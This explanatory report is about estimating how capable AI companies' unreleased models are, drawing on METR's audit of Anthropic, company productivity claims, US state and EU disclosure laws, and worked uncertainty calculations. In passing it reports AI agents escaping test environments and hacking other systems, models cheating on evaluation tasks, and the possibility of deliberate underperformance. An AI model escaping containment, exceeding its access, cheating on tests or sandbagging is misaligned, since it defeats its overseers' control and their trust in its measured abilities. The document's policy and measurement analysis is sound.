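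How much to add to an old score depends on whether progress has sped up or jumped once. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 6. The index gains 21 points that year, 1.4 times the normal amount, though its underlying rate has not changed. Someone updating a three-month-old score measured after the jump should then add about 4 points. If the rate had really doubled, they should add 7 or 8.

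There may have been both a jump and faster growth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. The graph has too few points to settle the matter, but the choice of growth rate has little effect over short periods. Three months of progress would be about 6 points at dprkay's rate and 7 at METR's.

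On the same graph, two of the unnamed internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be different versions of one underlying model. The internal versions score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, a lead of about three weeks at the recent rate of progress. Brinton's average gap of 5 points is larger because it also counts the weeks when Anthropic's staff had a new model that customers couldn't yet use.

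### Why progress sped up

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, and that share applies on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), the figure Lifland and colleagues use. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

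The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that later took up METR's findings. On Epoch's public index, the industry's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with RL to work through problems at length. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one doubling, but Anthropic's came about a year later, in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's doubling may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving late. Coding agents cannot explain OpenAI's doubling, because they were not good enough in 2024.

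This could also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers in it, since some of them had accelerated earlier. It doesn't refute METR's view, which relies on internal evidence about Anthropic's research and concerns the causes of the present pace, not only its beginning. Two companies can also speed up by a similar amount for different reasons.

The cause of Anthropic's faster rate hardly matters for estimating its current models, since their scores are the same either way, but it determines whether that rate applies to other companies. If AI assistance is responsible, other companies with similar models may be speeding up too. If Anthropic was catching up in reasoning training, doubling OpenAI's recent rate would count the same improvement twice.

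### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could help competitors.

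METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had seen forecasts of how a future model would perform, which may have been the most useful item for estimating the internal frontier.

Publishing the evidence in full might not have ended the uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff involved agreed with the central estimate.

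Midway through the audit, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check would have provided more information about Anthropic's priorities than about how capable its models were, but the decision shows that a company can narrow access during an audit.

METR disclosed two possible sources of its own bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

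### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the wording of a summary can matter. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production software. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

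METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

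METR's criticism is fair. The public wording described the central estimate accurately but left out how close that estimate was to 2. Even METR's later, fuller analysis had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. A reader who took "not yet" to mean 1.3 or 1.5 would have considerably underestimated the pace.

The number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for faster progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic already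 has.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An estimator should not treat a company's statement that its models have not yet crossed a threshold as a measurement. The underlying estimate and its interval are far more useful, even if the company publishes only rounded figures.

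### Asking the staff

Companies have also measured progress by asking employees how much AI helps them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

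METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a major field supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case also relied on internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, which the company had not published. METR had received only some of that material.

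Later figures for how much AI helps staff vary widely, partly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times | Median change in the value of their work reported by 349 technical workers, in a METR survey |
| 4 times | Productivity gain from Mythos in Anthropic's staff survey |
| 8 times | Code added per Anthropic engineer in the second quarter of 2026, compared with the early 2020s |
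| About 12 times | Gain from internal models that Anthropic staff reported informally |

METR gives reasons to doubt even the lowest of these figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI assistance and technical employees who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. Employees may instead have been thinking of the tasks on which AI helped most, or of work they would not have done without it.

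Anthropic can observe how much code is written, but *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to correct for coding being only part of research. He calculated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The true gain would be smaller if AI writes longer code for the same job.

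Cotra argues that a large gain in researchers' output is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. She says capability depends on training compute and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of normal progress and compute kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

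Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate would take four times as much labor, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 times that staff report, which she finds surprising.

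The agreement is weaker than it looks because the result depends on labor's exponent. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range before the final adjustment would be about 2.7 to 4.8 times. Still, the calculation shows why it is a mistake to multiply the rate of progress by a staff productivity figure, since a twelvefold gain in labor could be consistent with a twofold gain in the pace of frontier progress.

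### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's main published figures measure performance on its own researchers' tasks rather than on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

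A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of around three hours. This may be much closer than it looks to the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for an internal Anthropic model seven months earlier, because METR's horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as METR found on its own code, three hours of the researchers' work could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours.

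Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. He converted the models' ECI scores into time horizons on METR's scale and compared them with the companies' internal data for the same models. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference between newcomers and experienced staff would not fully explain gaps of that size. The conversion also extends METR's scale well past the point where METR considers its tests reliable. But much of the remaining gap probably reflects a real difference between clean test tasks and everyday research, as METR's findings on judgement suggest.

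OpenAI's figures agree better with METR's on the rate of improvement. The rise from 23% to 46% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9. With β = 1, the time horizon grows by the same factor, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months, close to METR's 131 days. The comparison is rough because researchers may have handed over different tasks in October and given their agents larger budgets. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The pace of improvement may therefore depend on how reliable the agents need to be.

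According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has also reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. The speed test also suits AI agents well, because a program can time every attempt.

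Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress and a steady rise in its internal capability index, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

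Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had AI writing most of their code but reported very different rates of progress, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast a company's best models are improving. Both reports could be right, since Anthropic may have found better uses for its agents or may have been progressing more slowly before. The companies' use of different indices could also explain part of the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much without the underlying scores.

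In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Because this is an interview remark and not a measurement, it does not overturn the October figures, but it is a reason not to treat them as proof that the company's pace will stay the same.

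### Relying on evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's conclusions about Anthropic deserve different degrees of trust. The finding that benchmark scores rose faster has the most public support. METR published a graph of the scores, others have redrawn it, and nostalgebraist also sees the change in Epoch's independent index. Outsiders can dispute whether the scores rose 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast without confidential information.

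The claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much harder to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The same applies to METR's finding, which Lorica reports, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both are judgements by experts who saw far more than anyone else outside Anthropic, so they deserve weight, but estimates based on them should keep a wide range.

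Redaction probably did not reverse METR's main conclusion, because METR could publish its highest-level findings and say when missing evidence mattered. A greater risk is that Anthropic did not show METR something important, or that METR misread what it saw. Anthropic also has mixed incentives. Signs of rapid progress could attract investors, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive cited AI's growing role in building AI when he called for an industry slowdown in September. But Anthropic's public statement in August favoured a lower figure than METR's, so simple exaggeration is a less likely explanation for the result.

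Later releases will allow a partial check of the AECI scores. The internal models on METR's graph have dates and scores but mostly no names. If Anthropic identifies these models when it releases them or closely related ones, Epoch AI can score the public versions on its own index. If their relative positions match METR's graph, the AECI becomes more credible for models that are still internal. If the public versions fall well short, outsiders would have to find out whether the AECI scores were too high or Anthropic had weakened the models before release.

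## What regulators can demand to know

METR had access inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it. A few laws now require AI companies to tell governments something about their unreleased models. But lawmakers wrote these laws to manage catastrophic risks, so the required reports contain less about capability than someone estimating the frontier would like.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. All three cover general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, and each law applies to a company once it begins training such a model. Only companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must report on internal use.

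| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, for incidents, the attorney general |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
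| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California details come from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for company staff, and the New York details come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois column is based on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which lawmakers could still amend before the governor signed the act in July 2026.

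Most public information arrives only when a model is released. A large company must then publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card containing this information is enough. In New York and Illinois, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Giving a model to selected cyber defenders would therefore normally require a report, while giving it to METR for testing would not.

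Before release, officials have to rely on the quarterly summaries, which may come too late. Suppose a company reports on April 1 and July 1. If its staff start using a model on April 10 and the company releases it on June 10, the first summary to cover the model comes three weeks after the release. If companies used each model internally for two months before releasing it, and start dates were spread evenly over the quarter, this would happen to one model in three. Companies can also report on another reasonable schedule. New York's office has to agree to it, but in California the company only has to notify the state in writing.

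The summaries may also reveal little about capability. The laws require a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, but not test scores, training dates or a list of models. A company could report that the risk is low without revealing how strong its best model is. On a literal reading, a company that made no assessment in a given quarter would have nothing to summarise, although each law also requires it to describe how it assesses such risks.

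Outsiders will not see the summaries. Before passing SB 53, California lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements, made the summaries confidential, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee report. New York and Illinois also exempt the summaries from their freedom of information laws. New York's office must publish a yearly report from 2028, but the only figures it has to include are anonymised totals for safety incidents.

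Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company and may see unredacted documents, though the company can insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the engrossed bill, even the state's own agency receives the redacted version. The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the law, not how capable its models are. An audit might reveal that a company never assessed its strongest internal model, but it would not produce a score for that model.

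The most useful clause for nowcasting is in New York's law. It lets the responsible office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to ask for capability scores without a new law, although a company might argue in court that such a rule goes beyond the law's purpose.

A federal law could go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that transparency alone was not enough. In October 2026 the advocacy group proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). If adopted, this requirement would help in estimating the rate of progress.

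### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its safety rules for the most capable general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and apply when a company offers the model in the EU. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. That can be before training ends, so the Commission could learn early that a new model is coming, though not how good it will be.

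Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The three state laws give officials no comparable power to test a model.

Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, so it must show compliance in other ways and may face more requests for information. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators under the Code should have adequate access, which may include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. An estimator needs much the same access to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

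The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) of access before release. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, evaluators who get the minimum will first see it about halfway through that period. Companies should also bring in independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Some models may therefore get no outside evaluation under the Code. Companies also don't have to publish everything they give the Commission.

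### Does the EU's research exemption cover internal models?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exclusion became important in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion puts such testing beyond the law's reach. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

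The lawyers base their argument closely on the Act's text. If a model that has never left the company is not legally a "general-purpose AI model", neither the duties for such models nor the power to evaluate them applies to it. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release.

There are good arguments on the other side. The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that an accidental escape does not meet this definition. Under Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the most capable general-purpose models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But courts can use a recital only to interpret the Act's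 articles, not to override them.

The exemption is also harder to justify when employees use an unreleased model for everyday work, such as writing software for customers, because they aren't researching the model. It is more convincing for a model that only a few researchers use in experiments.

The Commission's claim to information about an internal model is therefore probably strongest when the model is a newer version of one already on sale in the EU, and weakest when it is an entirely separate research model. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, analysts should treat evidence from the EU as covering only models at or near release.

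### Voluntary testing by governments

The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before release, but companies give them access voluntarily. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test major new models before and after release. The 30-day testing window in the US framework of June 2026 is voluntary too.

These agreements bring officials closer to the internal frontier than published scores do, because the tests happen before release. But the company still chooses which model to hand over and when. It has little reason to submit a model it never plans to release, and that model could be its best.

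Both institutes publish some results. In late 2024 they released joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, comparing each with earlier models in areas such as hacking, biology and software development. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) combined results from more than 30 models, mostly without naming them. In December 2026 AISI published its findings on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, about a month after the model's release. Named results are more useful for updating a particular score, since anonymous ones mainly help in estimating the rate of progress.

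### Questions that would narrow the estimate

None of these routes reliably gives a regulator the figures needed for a nowcast. A regulator with the power to ask, or a company's cooperation, could get most of them from nine questions:

| Question for the company | Uncertainty it reduces |
|---|---|
| What do your best internal and best public models score on the same fixed tests, with the same settings? | Size of the internal lead |
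| When did training of the tested version end, and when could most staff first use it? | Age of the score |
| How many tokens and dollars did each task take, and what was the score at half that budget? | Whether more budget would raise the score |
| Which scaffold and tools did the model have, and did you test a version without refusals? | Weak elicitation or holding back |
| What did it score on new questions that we wrote? | Contamination |
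| In how many successful runs did the model cheat, and how did you check? | Cheating |
| Who may use the model, and for what work? | Whether it counts as internal or public, and how much it could speed up research |
| Do you have a stronger model, including one still in training or on hold? | Whether the score is already out of date |
| How do you divide computing power between training, research and customers? | Likely pace of progress |

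The first question is the most valuable because outsiders can usually test the public model, but only the company can run the internal one. Asking for both scores under the same settings also removes errors that affect both models equally. If a poor scaffold lowers both scores by 3 points, the gap between them doesn't change. The comparison still won't be perfect because newer models often gain more from a large budget, so the regulator also needs the score at half the budget to see whether performance had levelled off.

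Two dates are more useful than one because training has no single end. A company may finish pretraining in March, run reinforcement learning until May and keep adjusting the model until its release in July. The date when most staff could first use the model is easier to define. Brinton could estimate Anthropic's internal lead at about 5 points largely because METR had published those dates alongside the scores. Allowing for the period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable raises the estimate only to 5.4 points.

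New questions lose their value once the company has seen them. A regulator should write a fresh set for each round, or have an official watch the company run the questions on an isolated computer. Illinois's rules for auditors, which allow review on the company's premises, could serve as a template.

The question about computing power comes partly from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 measures of how far AI is automating AI research and what effects this has. The paper recommends that governments collect four of them confidentially, including how companies distribute their computing power and how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of staff. It stresses that no single measure tracks automation perfectly. A company that shifts a large share of its computing power to research may progress faster than its past scores suggest,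 but it may just be running more failed experiments.

Regulators also need protection against misleading answers. The state laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and an inflated or selective test score may not count as a statement about risk. Employees offer another check, and California protects those who report their company to the government with reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. Regulators will also find it easier to spot selective wording like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" if they ask for raw results as well as a summary.

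### The case for secrecy

Companies have real reasons not to publish the answers, the first of which is competition. Details of a company's scaffold, training methods or division of computing power could help rivals copy its progress. A score alone reveals much less, but it can still show rivals that a certain level is achievable and encourage them to spend more to reach it.

Security is the other main concern. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, describes unreleased models as something adversaries desperately want to steal. A published ranking would show thieves which company to target. Outside organisations with confidential access are potential targets too. METR's *Updates* report that attackers stole a key for using public models from METR in 2026, and later that year systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive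 information, but a better-funded attacker might.

METR accepts that openness can reduce security. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), it argued that companies need not share everything about their unreleased models but should disclose dangerous capabilities and explain how they will manage the risks. In a newer proposal, METR asks developers to work with it to produce and publish evidence on what their internal incidents reveal about their models' aims, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up capability growth. Only the last bears directly on where the frontier is, but companies may be most reluctant to discuss it.

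The argument for publishing results, and not just reporting them to regulators, is that others can check the conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of outside auditors is premature while companies make no standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is less of a problem for capability, since test scores are already fairly standardised. But outside researchers have corrected and reinterpreted METR's published figures many times, which they couldn't have done if only a regulator had seen them.

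Some people also distrust the evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. When Anthropic's chief executive promised in September to give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR's staff have social ties to the company, METR is too small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

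METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but that answers only part of the criticism, since Anthropic narrowed the scope of METR's autumn audit midway. METR's lack of authority matters less for estimating capability than for enforcement, because an evaluator can measure a model without the power to punish its developer, provided that the company cannot choose which results to show.

### What could safely be public

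Giving regulators more information than the public would remove much of the conflict. Regulators could receive all nine answers, and the public could later receive only the main scores.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish figures for the whole industry instead of each company. This protects individual companies, but an average would be a poor guide to the frontier. If three companies' best internal models scored 158, 161 and 170, the average would be 163, 7 points below the best model. A regulator could instead publish the highest score without naming the company, but the other two companies could still work out how far behind they were, and the leader would learn that it was ahead.

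Publishing scores after a delay protects companies better and adds little uncertainty to the estimate. Suppose models gain one to two points a month, and outsiders believe the internal lead is between one and six months. The correction for the lead could then be anywhere from 1 to 12 points. If a regulator instead published the best internal score three months late, the estimator would need to add 3 to 6 points for progress since then. The uncertainty would shrink from 11 points to 3, apart from measurement error and the chance of a sudden jump. Many of the models may also have gone on sale within those three months, so their scores would no longer be much of a secret.

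The schedule would have to be fixed in advance. A company that can choose when to report may skip the quarter in which its best model makes a large jump, and the published series would make progress look slower than it is. With fixed dates, outsiders would at least notice a missing report and know to widen their range.

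## Combining the evidence into one estimate with a stated range

Until regulators publish figures like these, outside estimators have to apply several uncertain corrections to an old public score. It is better to give each correction its own range and combine them with a simple simulation than to add up the central values, which gives a single number without showing how wrong it could be. Adding up all the lowest values, then all the highest, gives too wide a range, because the corrections are unlikely to be all low or all high at once.

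### From separate corrections to one range

Time horizons are easiest to combine in doublings, because their errors multiply. The interval around METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reached down to less than half that figure and up to more than five times as much. Logarithms to base 2 turn such factors into steps that an estimator can add and subtract:

log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + (a + L) / T + e − c

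H₀ is the measured horizon, a is the months of public progress since then, L is the internal lead in months, and T is the number of months per doubling. The elicitation gap e and the effect of undetected cheating c are both measured in doublings, so adding half a doubling makes the horizon 1.4 times as long. An index such as the ECI needs no logarithms, because its progress is already in points per month.

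The estimator then gives each input a central value and an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above. The estimator should label the ranges that come from judgement rather than data, so that readers can substitute their own.

The simulation, which can be run in a spreadsheet, draws one value for each input, applies the formula and repeats this 10,000 times. When the results are sorted from lowest to highest, the middle one is the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th are the ends of the 80% range.

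Errors that affect several inputs need special care. For example, the same doubling time applies to both public progress and the internal lead, so each run should draw it only once. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out, but an error shared across tasks could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The examples below leave out this shared error, so their results apply only to METR's own scale of human times.

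A result at a test's ceiling, such as "16 hours or more", counts as a censored reading in the calculation. Simulated values that were more likely to produce that result get more weight.

### A backtest for March 2026

March 2026 is a useful test case because METR later published a result for a model that was still internal that month. The best public model on METR's scale was then Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. This example assumes a value between the two, 105 days.

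| Assumed internal lead | Doublings | Internal frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 | 15 hours |
| 2.5 months | 0.7 | 20 hours |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 49 hours |

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for roughly one month before the company published its results, and seven months is OpenAI's delay with GPT-4. The middle value is Shlegeris's estimate of what inside information is worth, not a measured lead, and is included only as a convenient value between the other two. He published it later that spring, so a strict backtest could not have used it.

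METR measured the early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That result is consistent with both 20 and 49 hours. It also doesn't firmly rule out 15 hours, because METR's 95% interval started at 8.5 hours.

The reading can still shift the probabilities a little. Suppose an estimator had given leads of one, 2.5 and seven months chances of 30%, 50% and 20%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. With an error of that size, the chance of a reading of 16 hours or more was 45% for a one-month lead, 63% for 2.5 months and 95% for seven. Multiplying these by the starting chances and rescaling gives 21%, 49% and 30%. A seven-month lead has become more likely, but 2.5 months is still the most likely of the three.

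For a full estimate, the other inputs need ranges too:

| Input | Central value | 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 27 hours | METR's interval, made symmetrical in doublings |
| Doubling time | 105 days | 89 to 131 days | METR's two trends, with an assumed middle |
| Internal lead | 2.5 months | 1, 2.5 or 7 months | Assumed chances of 30%, 50% and 20% |
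| Elicitation gap | +0.5 doublings | 0 to +1 | Assumed |
| Undetected cheating | −0.2 doublings | −0.4 to 0 | Assumed |

METR's interval extends further above 12 hours than below it. Making it symmetrical by cutting the upper end is a simplification, partly justified because most of METR's alternative analyses lowered the estimate.

Before the last two corrections, these inputs give an internal frontier of 21 hours, with an 80% range of 8 to 61 hours. This is the figure to compare with METR's reading, because METR's test of Mythos Preview would have needed the same two corrections. The nowcast gave a horizon of 16 hours or more a 64% chance, so it did reasonably well. However, METR tested both models on the same tasks, so the agreement is only weak evidence that those tasks give the right level.

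Adding the elicitation and cheating corrections raises the estimate to 26 hours, with a range of 9 to 80.

### Which input matters most

To see how much each input contributes to the width, an estimator can fix one at its central value and leave the rest uncertain:

| Input fixed | 80% range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 80 hours | 8.5 |
| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | 15 to 61 hours | 4.1 |
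| Internal lead | 10 to 61 hours | 6.2 |
| Elicitation gap | 10 to 76 hours | 7.6 |
| Doubling time | 9 to 79 hours | 8.4 |
| Undetected cheating | 10 to 79 hours | 8.3 |

The measurement of the public model matters most, followed by the internal lead. The doubling time hardly matters because it applies to only a few months of progress.

Adding long tasks would therefore narrow the range more than improving the trend line would. When METR raised its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

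The order can change from model to model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs instead of counting them as failures raised METR's horizon estimate from 11.3 to 71 hours, or 2.7 doublings. That increase is larger than the width of the 80% range for Opus 4.6's horizon in this example.

This kind of analysis also assumes that the starting figure was the right choice. METR (2026) fitted one slope to all models instead of a separate slope to each, which better predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The single slope implies a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6, which would lower the final estimate from 26 hours to 18.

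A different set of tasks can move the estimate much further. *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, with a 95% interval of 21.6 to 62.4. Starting from that figure would raise the final estimate to about 81 hours, just above the top of the range. Both estimates could be right, because the two projects measure different work, so "26 hours" is incomplete without "on METR's tasks".

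### The same calculation on an index

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. At that pace, a three-month lead equals about 4 points. If the pace is 1.9 times as fast, which is the central estimate in METR's autumn assessment, the same lead equals about 7 points.

Early 2026 can be used to backtest this method too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart. A three-month lead over Opus 4.6 would put the internal frontier at 157 at the slower pace and 160 at the faster one. Someone making the estimate in March would have had only the slower pace, so their estimate would have been about 4 points too low.

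The 8-point gap between the two models is about six months of progress at the old pace but only a little over three at the new one. A lead stated in months is ambiguous unless the estimator also gives the pace, so stating it in points is safer.

The estimated pace can depend on where an analyst places the start of the acceleration. Anthropic's data gave 28.8 points a year when the start was placed at Opus 4.5 and 67.4 when it was placed at Opus 4.6. At the higher rate, a three-month lead would be worth about 17 points. But the higher rate depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview, so it is a poor basis for extrapolation.

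The index also shows why combining extremes is a mistake. Suppose the 80% ranges are one to six months for the lead and 15.5 to 29.5 points a year for the pace. Multiplying the two low ends gives 1.3 points, and multiplying the two high ends gives 14.7. But if the lead and the pace vary independently, the 80% range for their product is only 1.7 to 11.3 points, with a median of 4.4. Adding this to 153 gives an estimate of 157 with a range of 155 to 164, which includes Mythos Preview's 161 but doesn't yet allow for errors in the scores.

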